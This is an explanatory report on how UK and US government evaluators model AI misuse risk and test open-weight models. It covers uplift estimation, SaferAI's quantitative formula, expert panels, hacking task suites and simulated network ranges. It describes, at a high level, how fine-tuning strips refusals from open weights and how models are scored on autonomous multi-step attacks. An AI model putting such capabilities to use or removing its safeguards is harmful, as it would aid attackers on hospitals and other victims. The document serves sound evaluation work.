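# How governments model and test AI misuse risk, and how they can assess open-weight models

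## Open-weight models and the government bodies that test AI systems

Governments have begun to test how much AI systems could help people who want to do harm. The best-known public bodies doing this are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their testing agreements are mainly with companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, which makes the testers' job harder because nobody can recall a published model if a later test finds something alarming.

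### Basic terms

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file of weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking anyone. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning and costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

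An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. People often call these models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. A **closed model** is one whose weights the developer does not release, so other people can use it only through the developer's services or a partner's. ChatGPT users, for example, send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, but never have a copy of the model.

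**Misuse** is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank. Harm that nobody intended is a separate problem.

A **threat model** describes who might cause a given harm, with what resources and by which steps. For example, a small gang with no skilled programmer might want to hold a hospital's files for ransom. It would have to get into the network, spread from one machine to the next, encrypt the files and collect the money without getting caught. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes such threat models for crime, which the institute's staff draw up with the Home Office (the UK interior ministry), national security officials and the police.

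**Uplift** is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. If the gang could have found everything it needed with a search engine, the uplift is small, even if the chatbot's advice was fluent. The institute's agenda includes a plan to measure uplift directly. People with little skill would attempt cyber tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and the researchers would compare how far each group gets.

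A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do things that would materially help someone cause serious harm. For example, an evaluator might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. The institute also tests whether a model will comply with criminal requests. A refusal in these tests is evidence about the model's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model is capable of answering.

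Safeguards come in two kinds. Developers train **model-level safeguards** into the model itself, so that it declines requests such as how to make a nerve agent. **System-level safeguards** operate around a hosted model. For example, a separate program can scan each message and block the nerve-agent question before it reaches the model, and the company can watch for customers who keep asking and close their accounts.

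### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The developer of a closed model controls every point at which people reach it, as the AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. If someone finds wording that gets the model to write attack code, the developer can therefore block that wording the same day, search its records for customers who used it and ban them. If the problem is more fundamental, the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it.

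If the model is open-weight, there are already copies on computers the developer doesn't know about. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. A content filter released with the weights is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Refusal behavior is part of the weights, so it is a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning can remove it too, and the institute describes this as quick and cheap. Taking down the download page can slow the model's spread but doesn't affect the copies people have already made.

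It is unclear how much harm this has caused so far. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are the strongest and most convenient. But much of the evidence RUSI cites comes from reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies that host models can see what their customers do with them. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine in this way, so the record probably undercounts the misuse of open-weight models by an unknown amount.

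### The case for open weights

The clearest benefit of open-weight models is private hosting. A hospital can run one on its own machines to summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a law firm or an army can do the same with documents it may not share. These users also benefit from the permanence that worries evaluators, because nobody else can alter their copy, raise its price or shut it down. A business that has built a product on a closed model has to adapt when the developer does any of these things.

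Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. Developers commonly charge nothing for the download, so users pay for computers and electricity. Users who would rather rent can choose among several companies that host the same model and compete on price, which is impossible when one firm holds the only copy. The largest open-weight models save less because they need server hardware far beyond the budget of a household or small firm. Smaller ones run on a good laptop, and a firm can fine-tune one for a narrow job such as sorting invoices.

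Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what goes on inside it, change it and measure the effect, and another team can repeat the experiment years later on the identical model. Hosted services rarely allow this. The AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It also credits them with wider red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults before somebody malicious does.

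The institute also lists lower market concentration as a benefit. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it. When one of them publishes its model's weights, a start-up or university in a country with no such company can build on that model.

Keeping a model closed would lose only some of these benefits. A developer can preserve part of the research value by letting chosen researchers study the closed model in depth, but users need the weights to host the model privately or to be independent of the developer. The loss also depends on which models are already available. A hospital that has a good open-weight model would miss only the new model's improvement over it.

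### The public evaluators

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, committed the institute to testing models wherever they come from, "open or closed".

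The institute is a unit within a ministry and answers to ministers. It was originally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* recounts. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* confirmed that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

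UK AISI sees models before release under agreements with developers, which The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes as voluntary. These agreements came under strain in September 2026, when The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* covered a model that the institute did not get. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would hold back new models and that the White House had asked them to wait for a US review.

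Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web also gave a milder reading, that one missing model may reflect a one-off decision, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. Later events fit the milder reading fairly well. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In December it reported on two OpenAI models, as CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Narayan conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

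The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, also dates from November 2023 and originated in an executive order by President Joe Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its main role remained more or less unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

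CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. From here on, this report uses the name CAISI, under which the centre published its 2025 and 2026 evaluations.

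According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from both the US and its adversaries. It formally answers to the commerce secretary through NIST. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two unnamed former officials said its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, at a time when the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

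CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, which it has with five US developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the renegotiation of the older two. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST does not say how many of the evaluations were of open-weight models.

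Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure capabilities better, because they learn little about what a model can do if it only refuses. The agreements also cover testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

The EU AI Office differs in that its access to models is based on law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI statute, the Commission can require developers to open general-purpose models to evaluation and can fine developers that refuse.

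These bodies meet in a network that launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It is a forum for comparing methods, and each member answers to its own government. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's first guidance for evaluators, including how to choose tests and how to make results from different testers comparable.

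Once a model's weights are public, any institute can download and test them without the developer's permission. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. But an institute needs the weights before release if its test is to inform the decision to publish them, and none of CAISI's five agreements is with a Chinese developer.

### Four questions about an open release

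France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time to first settle which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. For open-weight models, the decision is whether a developer should publish a model's weights or, if it already has, how everyone else should prepare. A public body advising on this decision needs to find out four things.

1. **What can the model do?** Evaluators need to know which steps of a threat model it can carry out or help with when they try hard to bring out its full ability.
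2. **What can it do after modification?** A user with the weights can strip out refusals, and can also train the model on material that its developer left out.
3. **What does it add to what exists?** If criminals can already get the same help from an older open-weight model or a textbook, publication changes little. The usual name for the added part is marginal risk.
4. **What can anyone still do about it?** Before release the developer can delay, publish in stages or keep the weights closed. Afterwards the remaining options lie mostly with other people, such as the hospital that repairs its software before the gang finds the flaw.

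## How a misuse risk model is built

A **risk model** takes a threat model, such as the one of the gang that wants to hold a hospital's files for ransom, and adds estimates of how often such attacks are likely to happen and how much damage they would do. People can then compare the danger with and without AI.

### From a harm to a bottleneck

Modellers first choose a harm and a unit to measure it in. For ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files, the usual unit is money. But an attack on a hospital can also kill patients, and a model that counts only dollars will rank it below a bank theft that costs slightly more and injures nobody.

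They then describe how many attackers there are and what skills, money, equipment and time they have. After that, they break the route to harm into stages, which for the hospital gang are getting in, spreading, encrypting the files and getting paid.

Far more attempts fail at some stages than at others. Suppose most gangs can trick a receptionist into opening an infected attachment but can't spread from the receptionist's computer to the rest of the network. Spreading is then the bottleneck, so an AI model that writes better emails would barely help these gangs, while one that could find a way from that computer to the patient records would help them a lot.

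Modellers next estimate the baseline, meaning how often such attacks succeed and what they cost when the attackers don't use AI. They then ask what AI changes. If they started with the AI, they would easily find impressive capabilities, but they wouldn't know whether the attackers had ever lacked them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* outlines this kind of modelling for crime. The institute's staff first ask how AI can help criminals today and how it will be able to help them later. They then pick out areas of crime and look for the critical stages at which AI could make criminals more successful. They also look for ways criminals could use AI to automate a crime, so that the same people can try it on many more victims.

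Three abilities worry them most: generating realistic audio, video and images, planning combined with web search, and acting without supervision. For example, a fraudster who phones pensioners pretending to be a grandchild needs a convincing voice and can make only one call at a time. Voice generation would supply the voice, and AI agents that make the calls would let the fraudster reach many pensioners at once.

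National-security and serious-crime specialists help with this work. They presumably know about plots that failed or were never reported in the press, and finding a bottleneck requires that knowledge. For cyber-attacks, the AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify damaging scenarios. It then defines the abilities a model would need for each scenario and how much expertise a person would need to draw them out. In its work on crime, the baseline is what people can already do with the internet and the dark web (sites reached through anonymising software).

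The institute has published very little of its threat models. Its account of its work on crime contains no worked threat model, list of stages or estimates. In its research agenda, the institute leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers chemistry and biology, because it says the work is too sensitive to publish its full methods. Withholding these details is reasonable, since a list of stages with the bottleneck marked would also help a criminal. But it means outsiders can't check whether the institute has found the right bottleneck.

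In the US, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It covers anticipating who might misuse a model and how, measuring the risk, deciding before release whether the risk is acceptable, and watching for misuse afterwards. Developers have to supply the threat models and estimates themselves. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and appears never to have issued a final version.

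### The formula

The most detailed public risk models come from outside government. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published a general method and an application to cyber-attacks in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the product of four factors:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success**

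The table works through the formula for ransomware gangs. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$10 million** | **$28.8 million** | **2.88** |

Without AI, 100 gangs make 200 attempts a year, of which 10 succeed. With AI, 120 gangs make 360 attempts, of which about 29 succeed. None of the four factors doubles, but the total nearly triples because the increases multiply. The uplift is 2.88 as a ratio, or $18.8 million a year. How much of that is marginal risk depends on what help the gangs could have got elsewhere.

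Keeping the factors separate is useful because each needs a different response. If AI mainly brings in new gangs, the police have more people to find, whereas hospitals need better defences if it mainly raises the success rate.

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. The baseline of 0.05 could come from a 0.5 chance of getting in, 0.25 of spreading, 0.8 of encrypting the files and 0.5 of getting paid (again, invented numbers). If AI raises the chance of spreading from 0.25 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the overall probability rises to 0.08, as in the table. If AI instead raised the chance of encrypting the files from 0.8 to 1, the overall probability would only reach 0.0625. A stage that attackers nearly always pass has little room for uplift, so SaferAI's researchers don't ask experts to re-estimate factors with a baseline probability of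 85% or more.

### Nine models of cyber-attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Their six steps were to choose the scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the baseline, pick test results to use as evidence about AI, have experts translate those results into new values for the factors, and combine everything into a total.

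To choose scenarios, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave hundreds of possibilities. They classified attackers on a scale from the US research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine they chose aren't a representative sample of all cyber-attacks.

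| Attack | Attackers | Target | Estimated harm with AI of late 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fake business emails | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher |
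| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Small companies | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Large companies | Lower |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Lower |

The researchers took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real incidents. It lists 14 tactics, which are attacker goals such as "initial access" (getting in) and "lateral movement" (spreading). It also lists techniques for achieving each one. The researchers included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

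Where an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, the model combines their probabilities. If a fake email works 30% of the time, exploiting a website flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. Engineers use similar reasoning in fault trees for nuclear plants and aircraft, and the AI Security Institute has adapted fault trees to study how AI systems might act outside human control.

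The baseline figures came from police and government agencies, security companies, the press and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. A specialist reviewed each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

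### From test scores to probabilities

The effect of AI is harder to estimate than the baseline because there are hardly any records of it. As indirect evidence, the researchers used scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They asked experts how an attack would change if a model could solve problems up to a certain difficulty.

They had tried this on a single stage earlier in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a crime group that sends targeted fake emails to a large American company and then has to create and install malware. Forecasters had put the chance of success at this stage at 25% without AI.

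In a two-hour online workshop, security experts considered five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human team from 7 minutes for the easiest to five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve every Cybench puzzle. If nothing else in the attack changed, total harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as high in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high in the second.

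These numbers come from very few people. Eleven experts agreed to take part, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts disagreed widely, and each had only 15 minutes per puzzle, including the discussion.

In the later, more careful study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine for a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For every factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors with five levels of ability each, so each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates per round. Because this was so much work, the human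 panel covered only this scenario.

For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a "red team" leader who breaks into companies' systems at their request, and had it reason through each estimate. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert, randomly draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution that shows how likely different totals are, given what the experts believe.

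Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because the plausible values are often lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $1 million, and the curve fitted to her answers runs from $0.5 million to $6 million. For quantities like this, the researchers calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which gives $1.75 million. The average is higher than her best guess because it includes the small chance of a very expensive attack.

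### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails. The estimates rose again, and became more uncertain, when the AI system was assumed to solve every task in both test suites.

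The researchers found no consistent difference in how much AI helps beginners and professionals. No single factor explained most of the uplift across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor. The attack stages with the largest gains tended to be gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The researchers found no clear sign that ransomware gangs would move from small companies to large ones.

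The two decreases look odd, because attackers could ignore an AI tool that made them worse. The estimates fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI to mislead attackers and slow them down. The method also lowered the average as a side effect, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the expensive outcomes. The decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI protects large companies or governments.

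Only the ransomware model for small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human panel's figure for the increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figure. This is a serious problem for the other eight models, which have no human estimates to compare with. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the totals, and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

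All nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. The researchers left out the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards because determined attackers could still get around those of leading closed models, but they suggest that a later version could include it. This probability would be close to 1 for an open-weight model. If it were 0.25 for a closed model, the added harm in the ransomware example would fall from $18.8 million to $4.7 million, so the same abilities could carry very different risks depending on how the developer released the model.

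### How far to trust the numbers

Expert judgement is the weakest part of the method. There is no record of attacks to check the answers against, and some of the panel's answers were doubtful. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, as if the expert had not noticed the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Experts who know they disagree with the rest of the panel should be less certain and give wider ranges. Some did, but others hardly widened theirs. The correlation between an expert's distance from the panel and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Even complete agreement among the experts would not guarantee that their estimates were correct.

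Another problem is that the stages of an attack aren't independent. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and pass any stage 90% of the time, while the other half pass 10% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, so multiplying the rates for two stages gives 25%. But the true chance of passing both is 41%, because the gangs that get through the first stage are mostly skilled. The researchers deal with this by asking experts how likely each stage is to succeed once the attacker has completed the one before.

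They don't do the same for the four main factors. If AI makes ransomware more likely to succeed, it also makes it more profitable, which should attract more gangs. Raising the number of gangs from 120 to 200 would raise the expected harm in the example from $28.8 million to $48 million. Defenders would also react. Hospitals that saw their neighbours pay ransoms might buy better backups, which would bring the harm back down. The nine models hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption may be reasonable for a small hospital over one year, but it is less plausible over longer periods.

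The method is least suited to rare catastrophes. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected yearly harm of $10 million, the same as the gangs without AI, but a government would not treat the two risks alike. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately, since their experts estimated the average harm and probably didn't allow enough for the worst cases. The probability that damage exceeds a given amount may also be more useful to decision-makers than expected harm.

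If a type of attack has never happened, modelers have no baseline to multiply. They can't calculate the uplift ratio, because it divides by the number of attackers without AI, which is zero, so they have to make up the number of attackers with AI. Biological weapons come close to this case. The lack of recent attacks puts a ceiling on the baseline, but it is little help in estimating how far above the baseline a new model could raise the risk.

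The researchers reply that people already make these judgements but express them in vague words. If one adviser thinks that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs and another disagrees, they may be arguing about the number of gangs, the success rate or the meaning of "significantly". Once both write down numbers, they can see where they disagree. Numbers can also be checked against events, so a model that predicts ten times the damage needs revision if the damage stays flat.

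This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't justify believing the total. Explicit estimates reveal disagreement only about factors the model includes. Two experts could agree on all four factors in the ransomware model and still disagree about the result because one expects companies to improve their defences. A more direct check would be to predict the outcome of an uplift experiment before anyone runs it, which Murray and colleagues say they want to do.

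### Why the assumed attacker changes the answer

Suppose a test shows that an AI model can help attackers spread through a hospital's network about as well as a competent hacker could. For a gang without a hacker, this could raise the chance of completing this stage of the attack from 0.25 to 0.4. A gang that already has one might start at 0.4 and gain nothing. Evaluators therefore can't turn the test result into a risk estimate until they have decided which kind of gang they are assessing.

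Many developers are vague about which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The most specific policy, from the US start-up Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe the attackers at all. Several companies promise to test their models under realistic conditions, but as Zhang points out, nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attackers it is meant to imitate.

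Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers publish their plans before a trial so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's scale combines several of these into levels. Its OC2 level describes one person who is good at information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

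A single scale from "novice" to "expert" can't represent an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another, so separate attributes are more useful in such cases. A retired virologist may know how to grow a dangerous virus but have no laboratory. An AI model that explains virology would help her little, but it could greatly help a group that has a laboratory and no virologist.

The attacker's time and money also affect how many attempts evaluators should allow in a test. If a model completes a task in 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. A company that hosts a closed model might block the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, but someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing. A test that allows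 only five attempts could therefore badly understate what a patient attacker would achieve.

The developer of an open-weight model can't correct the copies people already have, so it has to anticipate likely attackers before release, including those who will only appear years later. But Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they had in mind.

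## How cyber capabilities are tested

SaferAI's experts judged what AI adds to an attack partly from scores on public hacking puzzles. UK AISI has built its own tests and withholds details of the riskiest ones to prevent misuse, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests have become harder as models have improved. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that staff began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat, then gave them self-contained hacking exercises, and later had them attack whole simulated networks.

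### Narrow tasks

Each exercise in UK AISI's "narrow" suite contains a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To get it, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it, meaning use it to do something the system's owner never intended. Some exercises involve a website, some involve encryption, and others involve a program that the model has to understand without seeing its source code. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the right flag or doesn't.

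The full suite has 96 tasks. The institute uses a subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups these 70 tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

| Level | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst |
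| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with about 1–3 years in cybersecurity |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3–10 years |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with more than 10 years |

During an attempt, a simple program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so the model can see what happened and try something else. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model gets five attempts at each task, or 350 in all, and its score at each level is its average success rate.

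Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose one solves four of the eight expert tasks every time and never solves the other four, while another solves each of the eight in half of its attempts. Both score 50%. But an attacker using the second model could keep trying, and five attempts would give a 97% chance of solving any given task.

UK AISI also converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert. Staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

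In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, but the suite's tasks are too short to measure by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

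### A whole attack on a simulated network

A model that can solve separate exercises may be unable to link dozens of steps into one attack. UK AISI tests that ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which its experts have planted weaknesses.

The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, like the hospital gang after the receptionist has opened the infected attachment. The range mostly tests whether the model can spread to other machines, the stage at which that gang usually fails.

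Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators report the average number of steps the model completes per run and the number of runs in which it finishes the attack.

Counting steps gives partial credit, but it doesn't explain why a model stopped. A model that stops after step 11 may lack the skill for step 12, or it may have the skill but have lost track of a long plan. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

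### Results for closed models

The best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by December 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. Part of the improvement on expert-level tasks may come from a higher token limit, which the institute set at 50 million per attempt for that comparison.

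Models also improved quickly on the ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better on "The Last Ones" and also finished "Cooling Tower".

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Finished runs | True success rates compatible with the result |
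|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

In a joint assessment with UK AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones" by July, the best of them in 7 of 10 runs. But the public record doesn't cover every strong model. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

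### What ten runs can establish

The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because ten runs are very few. For a model that finishes three runs out of ten, the interval is 7% to 65%, the range of true success rates that statisticians conventionally treat as compatible with that result. A model with a true rate of 7% would finish three or more runs in about one of every forty such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

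The number of finished runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as three versus six finished runs about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a range that the older one couldn't, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. The average number of steps helps too, since it includes information from failed runs.

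Even a 7% success rate, the low end of the interval, could matter to a hospital. Ten independent attempts would cost about $850 and give a 52% chance of at least one success, if nobody at the hospital noticed the failures and locked the attacker out.

Wide intervals are more of a problem when evaluators want to show that a model is safe to release. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 runs with no successes. At $85 a run, that would cost about $25,500, which a government could easily afford. But 300 runs on one range would only measure how the model does on that network, and it might do much better on a different one.

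### Turning a software flaw into an attack

The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting a software flaw. At the lowest milestones, the model can only reach the faulty code and make it crash. At higher ones, it can read and change the program's memory. At the highest, it can run arbitrary code, which would let an attacker take control of the target. These distinctions matter because crashing a browser only disrupts the user, while running code through it may let an attacker steal the user's files.

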